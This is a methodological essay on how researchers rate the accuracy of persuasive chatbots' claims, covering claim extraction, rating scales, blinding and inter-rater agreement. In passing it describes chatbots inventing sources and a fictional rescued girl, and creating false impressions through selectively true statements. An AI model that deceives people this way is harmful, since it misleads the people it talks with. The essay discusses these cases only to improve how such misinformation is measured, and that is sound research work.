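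Extraction errors can also make a chatbot look more accurate than it is. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes an extractor that changes a person's date of birth while rewriting a sentence. If the new date is correct, the checker will mark a false statement as true. A language model that has learned how much rock Apollo 11 brought back could likewise change the 50 kilograms in the Moon reply to 22. Researchers can catch such changes by comparing each extracted claim with the original message before anyone looks for evidence.

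Recent checks of claim extraction have found few serious errors. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response and 13 were unclear without their context. *VetScore* (2026) reports extraction problems in 11 of 120 randomly chosen passages about veterinary medicine. Correcting them changed the scores of those 11 passages by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120. Both checks used fact-heavy answers, which are probably easier to split into claims than an argument with a skeptical participant. Extraction errors also matter more when the chatbot makes very few false or misleading claims. In the 2024 conspiracy study, the fact-checker faulted only one of 128 claims, so a single claim altered during extraction could have doubled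 the error rate or reduced it to zero.

Splitting claims does not necessarily make the verdicts more accurate, even when the extractor makes no mistakes. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting claims into two to four facts barely changed GPT-4's accuracy as a checker. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports a clear improvement on one dataset when each smaller claim came with its own evidence, and almost none when the checker received the same general evidence for all of them. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that breaking claims about numbers into questions made a language model's verdicts worse, mainly because some questions drew it toward side issues. Researchers who split claims finely should therefore expect to search for evidence on each smaller claim separately.

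### What a list of claims leaves out

A list of claims contains only what the chatbot wrote, so it can't show what the chatbot omitted. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England. It would get a high score for correctly stating that her father's annulment led to her exclusion from the line of succession, even though it leaves out how she returned to it and became queen.

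Splitting can also lose the connection between two facts, which a persuasive message often depends on. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. An extractor could list the victory and the reputation as separate claims, and a checker could then confirm both without checking whether the victory contributed to the reputation.

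Some sentences make no explicit claim but presuppose a false one. *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval* (Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that asks people to donate to Save the Children. In the paper's example, a language model drafts a reply about Maria, an invented girl it says the charity rescued from poverty. The program splits the reply into sections and checks only those that contain claims. It catches the story about Maria but doesn't check the closing appeal to help more children like her, which it treats as non-factual. If the story had come in a message outside the sample, the appeal would have passed even though it implies that Maria is real.

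A chain of true statements can leave a false impression. Suppose a chatbot is arguing against the theory that an agency covered up a chemical leak. It tells the participant that the agency released 4,000 pages of records, and that independent reviewers read every page and found no mention of a leak. These claims are all true, so the error rate is zero. But the agency withheld another 30,000 pages, and the participant wrongly concludes that reviewers have seen all the evidence. Min and colleagues acknowledge that FActScore may not suit text with "intentional or implicit deception". This limitation matters more for persuasion studies than for biographies, because researchers often instruct the chatbot to argue for one side.

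Researchers can account for omissions by measuring recall, the share of the relevant facts that a response contains. VeriScore estimates recall roughly. If a response has N claims, S of which the evidence supports, its precision is P = S/N. Its recall is R = S/K, with a maximum of 1, where K is the median number of claims that the tested models produced on that kind of task. The final score is 2PR/(P + R). A response with 10 claims, all supported, has a precision of 1, but if K is 20, its recall is 0.5 and its score is 0.67. The formula penalizes short answers, but a chatbot could reach K with supported but trivial claims and still leave out the 30,000 pages. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead compares each response with a list of relevant facts and can give the important ones more weight. In a debate about a conspiracy theory, someone would have to decide which facts a fair reply should include,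 and others could dispute that choice.

A simpler addition is to have the fact-checker read the whole message before splitting it, write down what a reasonable reader would conclude, and rate that conclusion separately. Different checkers may infer different conclusions, so these ratings should not count toward the error rate for claims, but they would at least record cases like the withheld documents.

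### Choosing the denominator

After the checker has rated the claims, researchers can combine the ratings in several ways. Suppose a study has three conversations:

| Conversation | Claims | False claims | Error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The pooled error rate is 3 false claims out of 25, or 12 percent. This is the chance that a claim drawn at random from the whole study is false.

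The mean of the conversation rates is (10 + 0 + 100)/3, or 37 percent. This is the share of false claims among the claims each participant read, averaged over participants. Each participant has equal weight, so the single claim in conversation C counts as much as all 20 in conversation A.

Two of the three conversations, or 67 percent, contain a false claim. This is the share of participants who saw at least one false claim. It rises as conversations get longer, even if the chatbot's accuracy stays the same. If each claim independently has a 5 percent chance of being false, a conversation with 4 claims has a 19 percent chance of containing a false one, and a conversation with 20 claims has a 64 percent chance.

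The splitting method affects these figures differently. If a finer extractor had split the one claim in conversation C into four, only one of them false, the pooled rate would fall from 12 to 11 percent, and the mean of the conversation rates would fall from 37 to 12 percent. The share of conversations with a false claim would still be 67 percent, because conversation C would still contain one. Researchers who report the mean should therefore be especially careful about how they split claims when conversations are short.

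Readers can't always tell which figure a paper reports. Min and colleagues define FActScore as an average over responses, but *OpenFActScore* (2025) describes it as the number of supported facts divided by the total number of facts, which sounds like a pooled rate.

A study needs a rule for conversations with no claims. Suppose there is a fourth conversation, D, in which the chatbot only asked questions. The pooled rate remains 12 percent. The share of conversations with a false claim falls to 50 percent, and D belongs in that denominator because its participant could have read a false claim but didn't. D's own error rate is undefined because it would be zero divided by zero. Leaving D out keeps the mean error rate per conversation at 37 percent, while counting its rate as zero lowers the mean to 28 percent.

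FActScore leaves out responses in which a model declined to answer, and Min and colleagues recommend reporting how many there were. VeriScore gives the lowest possible score to a response with no supported claims. That makes sense for factual questions, because the response should contain facts. In a persuasion study, though, a conversation in which the chatbot only asked sympathetic questions would get the same score as one in which every claim was false.

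Automated extractors may also find claims where there are none. The biographies that Wanner and colleagues used included refusals, in which a model replied that it had no information about the person. When they removed the extracted claims that did not follow from the text, ChatGPT's score rose from 52.2 to 59.9 percent, while the score of Alpaca 7B, which never declined, hardly changed. Probably the extractor had invented claims from the refusals and the checker had counted them against ChatGPT.

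## Checking a claim and giving it a rating

Suppose a participant in a study believes that the council of Millbrook, an invented town, is hiding the fact that the tap water is poisoned. In March 2025 he asks the chatbot whether the water is safe to drink, and it answers, "State inspectors reported in 2021 that lead in Millbrook's water is below the legal limit." A fact-checker has to decide whether this claim is true.

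### From the claim to a verdict

The checker first identifies the assertions in the sentence. One is about a report (the inspectors published this finding in 2021) and the other is about the water. A checker who tests only the assertion about the report may answer the wrong question, even if the answer is correct. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) warn their annotators about this in *AVeriTeC*, a collection of 4,568 claims that journalists had already fact-checked. In one of their examples, the journalists had tested the Nigerian politician Peter Obi's figures for government spending, but an annotator wrote down the claim that he had given those figures, which could be true even if the figures were wrong.

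A checker can also make the opposite mistake and overlook the attribution. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes an automated checker that guards against this. If a claim contains words such as "said" or "according to", a language model checks whether the evidence establishes who said what and when. If it doesn't, the program can return "not enough information" instead of a verdict. When the speaker is a chatbot, both the attribution and the fact need checking, because a chatbot can attach a true fact to an invented source or a false claim to a real one.

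The checker also looks at the context of the claim. In *Principles of PolitiFact*, Adair (2013) explains that reporters at PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website, consider the question that prompted a statement and the comments around it. The Millbrook participant asked about drinking the water now, so a result from 2021 answers his question only if it still holds.

Next, the checker looks for evidence, starting with the inspectors' report rather than a newspaper story about it. EFCSN's *Code of Standards*, which organizations must meet to join the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, requires primary sources wherever suitable ones exist. Members must also find at least two sources for the central claim, unless only one is relevant. Two newspaper stories about the same report would add little, but the laboratory's original test results would be a useful second source. Members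 must present evidence both for and against a claim, so the checker also searches for tests that found too much lead.

Some of this work is tedious. In Pacific Standard's *Is There a Good Way to Fact-Check Public Figures in Real Time?*, a magazine fact-checker recalls checking one word in an article by asking the founder of a company that makes prosthetic testicles for neutered dogs whether it sold them singly or in pairs.

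WRAL's *Our on-the-record sourcing* (2019) explains that PolitiFact's reporters always try to contact whoever made the statement. This standard step doesn't carry over to chatbots, because when a checker asks a chatbot where it found a figure, the model generates a new answer, which may name an invented source.

The checker must also know which date to judge the claim by. In Millbrook, the inspectors measured 9 micrograms of lead per liter in 2021, just under the limit of 10, but 14 micrograms in 2024. Training data that ended in 2023 could not have included the newer result. But the participant still received outdated information, so a study of how often a chatbot misinforms people should use the date of the conversation.

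PolitiFact judges statements by the information available when the speaker made them. Schlichtkrull and colleagues followed a similar rule by giving annotators a search engine meant to show only pages published before the claim, although it sometimes got the dates wrong. This rule is fair to politicians, who can't be expected to know the future, but it works less well for measuring a chatbot's error rate. If the inspectors had taken their new samples before the conversation but published the results a month after it, the chatbot would still have misinformed the participant. Researchers who want to count such cases should let the checker use the later report.

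Finally, the checker writes a justification. For the Millbrook claim, it could be: "The 2021 report gives 9 micrograms, under the limit of 10, but the 2024 report gives 14. I rated the claim misleading because the reply leaves out the newer result, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the water meets the limit."

A checker's reasoning may include steps that are not in the evidence, and other people can assess those steps only if the checker writes them down in a justification. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give the example of a claim that half of a population group had received a vaccine by February 1. The evidence shows that 33 percent had by January 31. To reject the claim, the checker has to make the sensible assumption that the figure did not jump by 17 points in a day.

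Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested whether their evidence was sufficient by showing it to a new annotator, who had not seen the journalists' article and gave an independent verdict. The two verdicts differed for about a quarter of the claims, and other annotators researched those claims again. The researchers discarded any claim on which the verdicts still differed. Discarding these claims makes sense for a dataset meant to test software, but in a study of a chatbot's accuracy it would remove the hardest claims from the sample.

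News organizations usually have an editor review the verdict. According to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* (2019), a PolitiFact reporter suggests a rating and three editors vote on it, with two votes deciding. Before voting, they discuss whether the statement could be read another way and how they rated similar statements. A researcher with only one fact-checker can at least ask her to log difficult decisions so that she treats later, similar claims the same way.

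### What the checker should not know

The checker needs the conversation and its date. She should not know which experimental group the participant was in, what the researchers expect to find, or which model wrote the messages. Hiding this information is called blinding.

Suppose researchers expect a more persuasive chatbot to be less accurate than an ordinary one. Each chatbot made 1,000 claims, of which 40 are plainly false and 60 are borderline. A checker who knows the hypothesis and which chatbot made each claim counts 40 of the borderline claims as wrong for the persuasive chatbot but only 20 for the ordinary one. The error rates are then 8 and 6 percent, although a checker who was equally strict with both would have found no difference.

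Expectations can also affect how hard a checker searches. A checker who knows that an older model wrote a message may keep searching until she finds a mistake, then accept a similar claim from a newer model after one search.

EFCSN requires its members to apply the same standards to equivalent claims, whoever made them. Journalists almost always know who the speaker is, so they have to rely on self-discipline. Researchers can hide the source from the checker by shuffling the messages from all groups and removing the group labels, the model names and the participants' belief ratings. This blinding is rarely complete, because a checker can infer something about the model's instructions from a message that argues for a conspiracy theory. Researchers can ask the checker to guess the group for each message and report how often the guesses were right.

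When Costello and colleagues report the ratings of the 128 claims in their 2024 conspiracy study, they don't mention whether the fact-checker knew the purpose of the experiment. They also asked the fact-checker to look for political bias in the claims. Blinding might have mattered more there, because judging bias is more subjective than checking a date.

### Rating scales

Costello and colleagues report their ratings as true, misleading or false. This scale separates false statements from accurate ones that give the wrong impression. The rater has to decide how inaccurate a claim must be to count as false, for example whether "400 pipes" is true if the town replaced 380. The scale has no label for claims the rater can't verify. The passage reporting the ratings also doesn't define "misleading".

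PolitiFact uses six ratings: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire. Having six ratings preserves more information about accuracy, but a single rating can combine different faults. According to Adair, a Half True statement is partly accurate but leaves out important details or takes things out of context, so the rater has to weigh wrong facts against missing ones. A claim is rated Pants on Fire instead of False if it is ridiculous, which has little to do with how inaccurate it is. A researcher who wants an error rate must also decide which ratings count as errors, and including Half True could change the rate a lot.

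Another common scale describes the evidence, with the labels "supported", "refuted" (or "contradicted") and "not enough evidence". It distinguishes a claim that the evidence contradicts from one that nobody has proved. The rater has to decide when a failed search counts as evidence against the claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues let annotators mark "Shakira is Canadian" as refuted, even without a document that denies it, because there is so much information about her that a connection to Canada would have turned up. They chose "not enough evidence" for a claim that Kenya's pandemic curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence, because records of an earlier one might not be online.

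The rater also needs rules for claims with several parts. If one part is refuted and another lacks enough evidence, Schlichtkrull and colleagues rate the whole claim "refuted". If one part is supported and another lacks enough evidence, they rate the whole claim "not enough evidence".

A fourth label covers conflicting evidence and cherry-picking. Xu (2026) points out in *Cherry-pick Override* that conflicting evidence differs from insufficient evidence. Further searching may settle a claim that lacks evidence, but a conflict can remain even when no evidence is missing. One example is the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three language models still rated the claim "refuted". The panel chose "supported"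 or "refuted" for 18.7 percent of the 150 claims labeled as conflicting in the dataset, even though its instructions described the conflict label in detail.

Researchers can also ask raters for a score. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* used a scale from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and its human fact-checkers scored both the individual claims and the whole message. Scores preserve small differences, and researchers can recalculate the error rate with another cut-off without having the claims rated again. But a single score doesn't show what kind of doubt the rater had. A score of 50 could mean that half of the claim is wrong, that it is accurate but misleading, or that the rater found no evidence. If the cut-off is 50, the researchers have to decide whether a score of exactly 50 counts as an error, and their decision applies to all three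 kinds of claim.

Two sets of claims can have the same average score but different error rates. If 100 claims all score 90, the average is 90 and no claim falls below a cut-off of 50. If 90 claims score 100 and the other 10 score 0, the average is still 90, but a tenth of the claims are completely wrong.

### The meaning of "misleading"

A claim is misleading if its words are accurate but a reasonable reader would draw a false conclusion from it. Raters can easily overuse this label because every sentence leaves something out. To help avoid this, a rater should write down the false conclusion and the missing fact that would correct it. If she can't do both, she should rate the claim as true.

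Missing context is the simplest case. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give the example "Alice has never lost an election", where the evidence shows that she has only run unopposed. A reader would conclude that voters had repeatedly chosen her over an opponent.

A claim can also suggest a cause without stating one. Both facts in "The town installed cameras in 2020, and burglaries fell by a third" may be accurate, but the sentence is misleading if burglaries fell just as much in nearby towns without cameras. If the chatbot writes that burglaries fell because of the cameras, the cause is part of the claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tell annotators to rate the causal link in such cases rather than the two facts it connects, so the claim could be refuted even if both facts are right.

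Outdated figures are harder to classify. "Millbrook has 9 micrograms of lead per liter" is false in 2025, because the latest measurement is 14. "Millbrook had 9 micrograms in 2021" is true, but it is misleading if the chatbot gives it in answer to a question about today's water. The same sentence would be true and not misleading in a conversation about the town's history. Claims about a whole period are easier. Schlichtkrull and colleagues treat "Poland has had no terror attacks" as refuted, because there were none before 2015 but some afterward.

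### Five claims on two scales

The table rates five invented claims about Millbrook. On the evidence scale it uses only the three basic labels.

| Claim | What the checker finds | True, misleading or false | Supported, refuted or not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town's water comes from wells. | It comes from a reservoir. | False | Refuted |
| Inspectors reported in 2021 that lead was below the limit. | They did, but it was above the limit in 2024. | Misleading | Supported |
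| Lead poisoning fell because the town replaced its pipes. | Both things happened, but a ban on lead paint began in the same year and nobody studied the cause. | Misleading | Not enough evidence |
| The toxicologist Ellen Marsh declared the water safe in 2020. | There is no trace of Marsh or her statement. | False | Not enough evidence |
| The mayor drinks a glass of tap water every morning. | There is no record either way. | No suitable label | Not enough evidence |

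The scales agree only on the claim about the wells. If researchers count both false and misleading claims as errors, the error rate is 80 percent, or four of the five claims. If they count only refuted claims, it is 20 percent.

The verdict on Ellen Marsh follows the guidelines of Schlichtkrull and colleagues, though it may seem too generous. Annotators can reject a quotation if they find other statements by the same person and can show that a record of this one should exist. If both the person and the quotation are fictional, there is nothing to find, and annotators should choose "not enough evidence". A chatbot that misquotes a real scientist can therefore get a worse verdict than one that invents the scientist. Researchers who study chatbots should add a separate label for sources that the checker could not find after searching the obvious places.

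### Claims that nobody can verify

Suppose a checker examines 200 claims and finds that 152 are true and 8 are false. She can't verify the other 40.

If researchers check 200 claims and find 8 false and 40 unverifiable, the error rate depends on how they treat the unverifiable claims. If they drop them, it is 8 out of 160, or 5 percent. If they count them as errors, it is 48 out of 200, or 24 percent. If they report them separately, 4 percent of the claims are false and 20 percent are unverifiable. The true share of false claims could be between 4 and 24 percent.

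Dropping the 40 claims gives the right error rate only if they are false as often as the rest, which would make 2 of them false. The real number is probably higher, because invented studies and quotations leave no trace. If half of the 40 were false, the true error rate would be 14 percent.

A study could reasonably count a claim as an error if a chatbot states it as fact and the checker can't verify it. Adair puts the burden of proof on the person who makes a claim, and many fact-checking organizations reject claims for which they find no support. But some unverifiable claims are true, and the number of claims rated unverifiable depends on how long the checker searches. Annotators for *AVeriTeC* could stop after ten minutes if they hadn't found enough evidence. With an hour for each claim, they would probably have chosen "not enough evidence" less often.

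How researchers treat unverifiable claims can also change a comparison between chatbots. Suppose a second chatbot makes 200 claims, of which 8 are false and the rest are verifiably true. Its error rate is 4 percent under every rule. The first chatbot looks almost as accurate if the researchers drop its unverifiable claims, but its error rate is six times as high as the second's if they count them as errors. Reporting the shares of true, false and unverifiable claims separately lets readers see why the results differ.

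### Severity

A simple error rate doesn't show how serious the errors are. If one chatbot gets the year slightly wrong in five of 100 claims and another invents a medical study in five of 100, both have an error rate of 5 percent.

Fact-checking organizations partly avoid this problem by choosing what to check. PolitiFact looks for significant statements and avoids obvious slips of the tongue. A random sample of a chatbot's claims has no such filter, so trivial errors count too.

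Researchers can ask the checker to rate severity separately. EFCSN makes a similar distinction for its members' own mistakes, and counts a mistake as substantial if it fundamentally changes the conclusions of an investigation or clearly departs from the organization's methods. For a chatbot, an error could be substantial if correcting it would remove a reason the chatbot gave for its conclusion, or if someone could come to harm by acting on it. Getting the year of the Moon landing wrong by one would usually be minor, but it could be substantial if the participant's theory depended on the order of events.

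A score from 0 to 100 does not measure how serious the errors are. A message that gives the right drug but ten times the right dose is mostly accurate but could kill someone. Researchers could instead count 1 point for each minor error and 10 for each substantial one. The chatbot with five wrong years would then have 5 points per 100 claims, and the one with five invented studies would have 50. But those weights are arbitrary, so it is better to publish the number of errors of each kind and let readers choose their own weights.

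### Claims without a clean verdict

Some critics think fact-checkers give definite verdicts on questions that have no definite answer. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, objected to rating a statement with several facts as if it contained one, and to calling predictions accurate or inaccurate before the predicted events could occur. They argued that fact-checkers wrongly assume that facts are unambiguous and need no interpretation.

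Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that the two critics had drawn some of their examples from organizations that did not check facts regularly or consistently. She also pointed to agreement among fact-checkers as a sign of their accuracy. Uscinski answered in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* (2015) that shared political bias could produce the same agreement, and that she had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about causes.

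PolitiFact's Adair accepts that reasonable people can reach different conclusions about a claim. PolitiFact examines the parts of a compound statement before rating the whole, and it publishes its sources so that readers can judge for themselves.

The complaints about compound statements and predictions matter less for chatbot studies, because a careful extractor has already split the compound statements and removed the predictions. Claims about causes remain difficult. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, criticizes PolitiFact for rating Donald Trump's statement "I've stopped six wars" as mostly false. Checking whether he stopped a war would require knowing what would have happened without him, and the commentary recommends that fact-checkers stick to claims they can test objectively. *Fact-Checking in Journalism* (Suomalainen, Nykänen and colleagues,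 2025) also treats causal relations as one of three basic problems for fact-checking, but proposes ways to deal with them.

Excluding every causal claim would go too far for a study of persuasion, because a chatbot often changes people's minds by telling them what caused something. Some causal claims, such as the claim that smoking causes lung cancer, also have strong evidence. Researchers can mark the causal claims before anyone rates them, allow "experts disagree" as a verdict, and report the error rate with and without these claims, so that readers who distrust verdicts about causes can use the rate that leaves them out. If a chatbot makes 10 errors in 200 claims, and 7 of them are among 50 causal claims, its error rate is 5 percent overall and 2 percent for the other 150.

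## Agreement and bias among raters

In the 2024 conspiracy study, a single fact-checker rated the 128 claims. A lone rater may be stricter than most people, misunderstand a technical subject, or grow careless near the end of the list, and readers could not tell this from her ratings alone. Asking her to rate some claims again a month later may expose carelessness, but not a fixed habit such as trusting any statistic with a plausible source.

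### Independent rating and adjudication

Two raters are independent if each searches for evidence and reaches a verdict without seeing the other's work. After the researchers compare the verdicts, the raters discuss their disagreements or a third person settles them, which is called adjudication. Researchers should calculate agreement from the verdicts given before adjudication, because raters who have discussed a claim usually end up with the same rating.

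For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) hired three freelance fact-checkers to research 207 news articles, with up to 30 minutes for each. After a trial of 20 articles, the researchers gave the fact-checkers feedback and discussed any large disagreements. These were reasoned differences of opinion, not misunderstandings or sloppy work. The fact-checkers then rated the remaining articles without communicating.

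To save money, researchers may give the second rater only the claims that the first rater flagged as wrong. She can then clear a true claim that was flagged by mistake, but she can't find a false claim that the first rater missed, so her review can't raise the error rate. Adding a random sample of the accepted claims gives her a chance to find some of the missed errors.

Researchers also need a rule for combining verdicts. Suppose two raters each flag 2 of 128 claims, with no overlap. Each rater alone would report an error rate of 1.6 percent. If one flag is enough to count a claim as wrong, the rate is 3.1 percent, and if both raters must flag it, the rate is zero. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) uses two datasets with different rules, both made up of news summaries that people had compared with the original articles. In one, a summary passed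 only if all three experts gave it full marks for consistency. In the other, each sentence needed approval from two of three experts.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of claims to which both raters gave the same verdict. These are the verdicts on the 128 claims in the example:

| | Second rater: true | Second rater: flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| First rater: true | 124 | 2 |
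| First rater: flagged | 2 | 0 |

The raters agree on 124 claims, or 96.9 percent. That sounds excellent, but two people who each flagged 2 claims at random, without reading any, would usually do just as well. Cohen's kappa (κ) allows for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.96875. The chance agreement, p_e, depends on how often each rater uses each verdict. Each rater chose "true" for 126 of 128 claims, so the probability that both would choose it for a given claim by chance is (126/128)², or 0.96899. The probability that both would flag a given claim by chance is (2/128)², or 0.00024. p_e is the sum of these probabilities, 0.96924.

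κ = (0.96875 − 0.96924) / (1 − 0.96924) ≈ −0.02

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so these raters did slightly worse than chance. When almost every claim is true, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements can reduce kappa to zero or below. If the raters had each flagged 64 claims and still disagreed on only four, their agreement would still have been 96.9 percent, but kappa would have been 0.94.

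Kappa is also unstable when raters flag so few claims. It would have been 0.49 if the raters had flagged one claim in common, and 1 if they had flagged the same two. A kappa near zero therefore doesn't prove that the raters were careless, and they may well be right about the 124 claims they both accepted. But their 96.9 percent agreement doesn't show that they can recognize a false claim.

Researchers in this position should publish the whole table and report agreement on the flagged claims separately. If both raters flagged *a* claims, only the first flagged *b* and only the second flagged *c*, that agreement is 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*). In the example it is zero, and it would be 50 percent if one of the claims each rater flagged had been the same. The researchers can also print the four disputed claims with the adjudicated verdicts. To test whether the raters can spot errors, they can mix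 in 20 claims they know to be false, without telling the raters, and count how many each rater catches.

### More raters and ordered scales

Cohen's kappa works for only two raters. Fleiss' kappa handles more, but *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) points out that it treats the ratings as unordered categories. It would count a disagreement between "true" and "misleading" as heavily as one between "true" and "false".

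Krippendorff's alpha (α) can handle several raters, ordered scales and missing ratings:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same claim, and D_e is the disagreement expected after shuffling all the ratings among the claims. Researchers can decide how much each kind of disagreement counts. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. *CsFEVER and CTKFacts* (2022) reports an alpha of 0.56 for many annotators who checked Czech claims against news articles, though not everyone rated every claim. In *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (2020), two annotators reached 0.64. Alpha doesn't solve the problem of rare errors, and it is about −0.01 in the example with 128 claims.

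### Correlation and level

When raters give scores instead of verdicts, researchers often report the correlation (r), which is 1 if one set of scores rises in exact proportion to the other. It measures whether two raters put claims in a similar order with similar relative spacing, and a constant difference between their scores does not affect it.

Suppose one rater gives five claims 95, 85, 75, 65 and 55 points out of 100, and another gives the same claims 65, 55, 45, 35 and 25. Their scores have a correlation of 1, but if a score below 50 counts as an error, the first rater finds no errors and the second finds three. Researchers who want to show that two raters give similar scores should report the average difference between the scores and the error rate each rater would produce, as well as the correlation.

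The correlation between raters also depends on the mix of claims. Even imprecise raters' scores will correlate well if the claims range from obvious truths to complete fabrications. But if nearly every claim deserves a score between 90 and 100, two careful raters' scores may correlate poorly, because most of the variation comes from small differences in judgment.

### Agreement among professional fact-checkers

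Allen and colleagues asked their three fact-checkers for a category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) and for seven ratings related to accuracy, which they averaged into a score. The scores of any two fact-checkers correlated at 0.62 on average. The correlation was lower for the 109 political articles (0.56) than for the 98 others (0.69). All three fact-checkers chose the same category for 49.3 percent of the articles, two of the three did for 42 percent, and all three differed on 8.7 percent. Fleiss' kappa was 0.38. A separate panel of four journalists rated the same articles and agreed about as well, with an average correlation of 0.67.

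Studies that compare the published verdicts of fact-checking organizations often find more agreement. American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers 150 claims in advertisements from 2008 and 2012. The organizations reached similar conclusions on at least 95 percent of them in every comparison. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) collected 22,349 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact for *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* and found 749 claims that both had checked. The ratings conflicted on 228 of these claims (30 percent), according to their appendix *Procedure for manual examination of matching claims in disagreement*, but only one conflict remained after they adjusted for minor differences between ratings. *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news* (2023) describes a claim whose rating depended on whether "anyone" meant any American.

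Other comparisons also find that fact-checkers agree much more on whether a statement is false than on how false it is. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. According to Lee and colleagues, she collected 1,178 PolitiFact articles and 325 Fact Checker articles about the 2016 presidential candidates. Only about one statement in ten was checked by both organizations, and they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods. The abstract of an earlier version of her paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2017), gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 for the statements that both had rated.

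Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, compared the same two organizations on Donald Trump's statements as president. The organizations' deceptiveness ratings correlated at only 0.45. When Trump claimed to have won awards for environmental protection, the *Post* gave the claim its harshest ordinary rating, four Pinocchios. PolitiFact rated it Half True because he had once received an award for donating land in New York State.

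Markowitz and colleagues conclude that the *Post* and PolitiFact almost always agree on whether a statement is true or false. Their main comparison could hardly have shown anything else, since the *Post*'s database contained only statements it had judged false or misleading. They also searched the database for 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True and found only one. But some of the other 63 may be missing because the *Post* never checked them.

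Comparisons of published verdicts probably overstate how well two raters would agree on a chatbot's claims. News organizations choose statements they expect to settle, and one may read the other's article before publishing its own. The fact-checkers in the 2021 study worked separately on articles they had not chosen, which is closer to what raters do in a chatbot study. However, Facebook's algorithms had flagged many of those articles as likely false or misleading, so the articles may have been harder to rate than a typical chatbot message.

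### Fact-checkers and crowds

Allen and colleagues also recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each participant rated 20 of the articles after reading only the headline and opening lines, which took about 36 seconds per article. The researchers averaged the ratings of equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and compared the result with the three fact-checkers' average rating. When participants could see who had published the article, the correlation was 0.58 with eight ratings per article and 0.66 with 22, which the researchers describe as significantly higher than the 0.62 between fact-checkers.

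This comparison favors the crowd, because an average is easier to match than one person's ratings. If three fact-checkers correlate with one another at 0.62, an equally good fourth would correlate with their average at about 0.62 × √(3 / (1 + 2 × 0.62)), or 0.72. The 22 laypeople fell a little short of that, which is still impressive given that they did no research.

A crowd can be useful even when its members agree very little. *In Crowd Veritas* and *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021) report alphas of only 0.02 to 0.08 among crowd workers who rated political statements. Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that most of the crowd shares. Laypeople may also do worse on a chatbot's claims about an obscure document than on a news headline, since the headline and the publisher's name offer clues.

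### People and models reviewing each other's labels

Atasoy and colleagues used people to settle disagreements between human labels and two language models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models checked summaries for hallucinations, meaning statements that the original article did not support. Two adjudicators reviewed all 41 conflicts in a dataset of 235 summaries and 100 of the 242 conflicts in a dataset of 1,600. Before discussion, they agreed with each other on 88 percent of the conflicts they reviewed in the first dataset and 83 percent in the second.

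When both models disagreed with the original label, the final label agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases in the first dataset and 55 of 63 in the second. The original labels probably contained many mistakes, but the procedure also favored the models. The adjudicators, two of the researchers, could read the models' explanations before deciding, while the original labels had no explanations. If the adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, the researchers took a majority vote among five labels, two of which came from the models under evaluation.

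The adjudicators also did not review any summary on which both models agreed with the human label. If the human raters and both models missed the same error, it stayed in the data as a correct answer. Researchers who use this method can have the adjudicators review some of these cases, and hide from them which labels came from people and which from models.

### The accuracy gap between left and right

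Agreement can't reveal a bias that all the raters share, and people most often suspect a political one. Such a bias would matter a good deal for interpreting the results of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), which randomly assigned participants to talk with a chatbot that promoted one of two candidates in a national election. The standard instructions told the chatbot to be respectful and "fact-based". In the American experiment, the researchers also varied whether the conversation was about policy or the candidates' personal qualities.

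Perplexity's Sonar Huge, a language model with web access, scored the accuracy of the American chatbots' messages from 0 to 100. In all three countries, the chatbot for the right-leaning candidate scored lower on average. Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) gives the numbers of participants in Canada and Poland.

| Election | Participants | Right-leaning candidate | Opponent | Gap in average score |
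|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | Trump | Harris | 22.5 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | Nawrocki | Trzaskowski | 6.3 points |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | Poilievre | Carney | 4.7 points |

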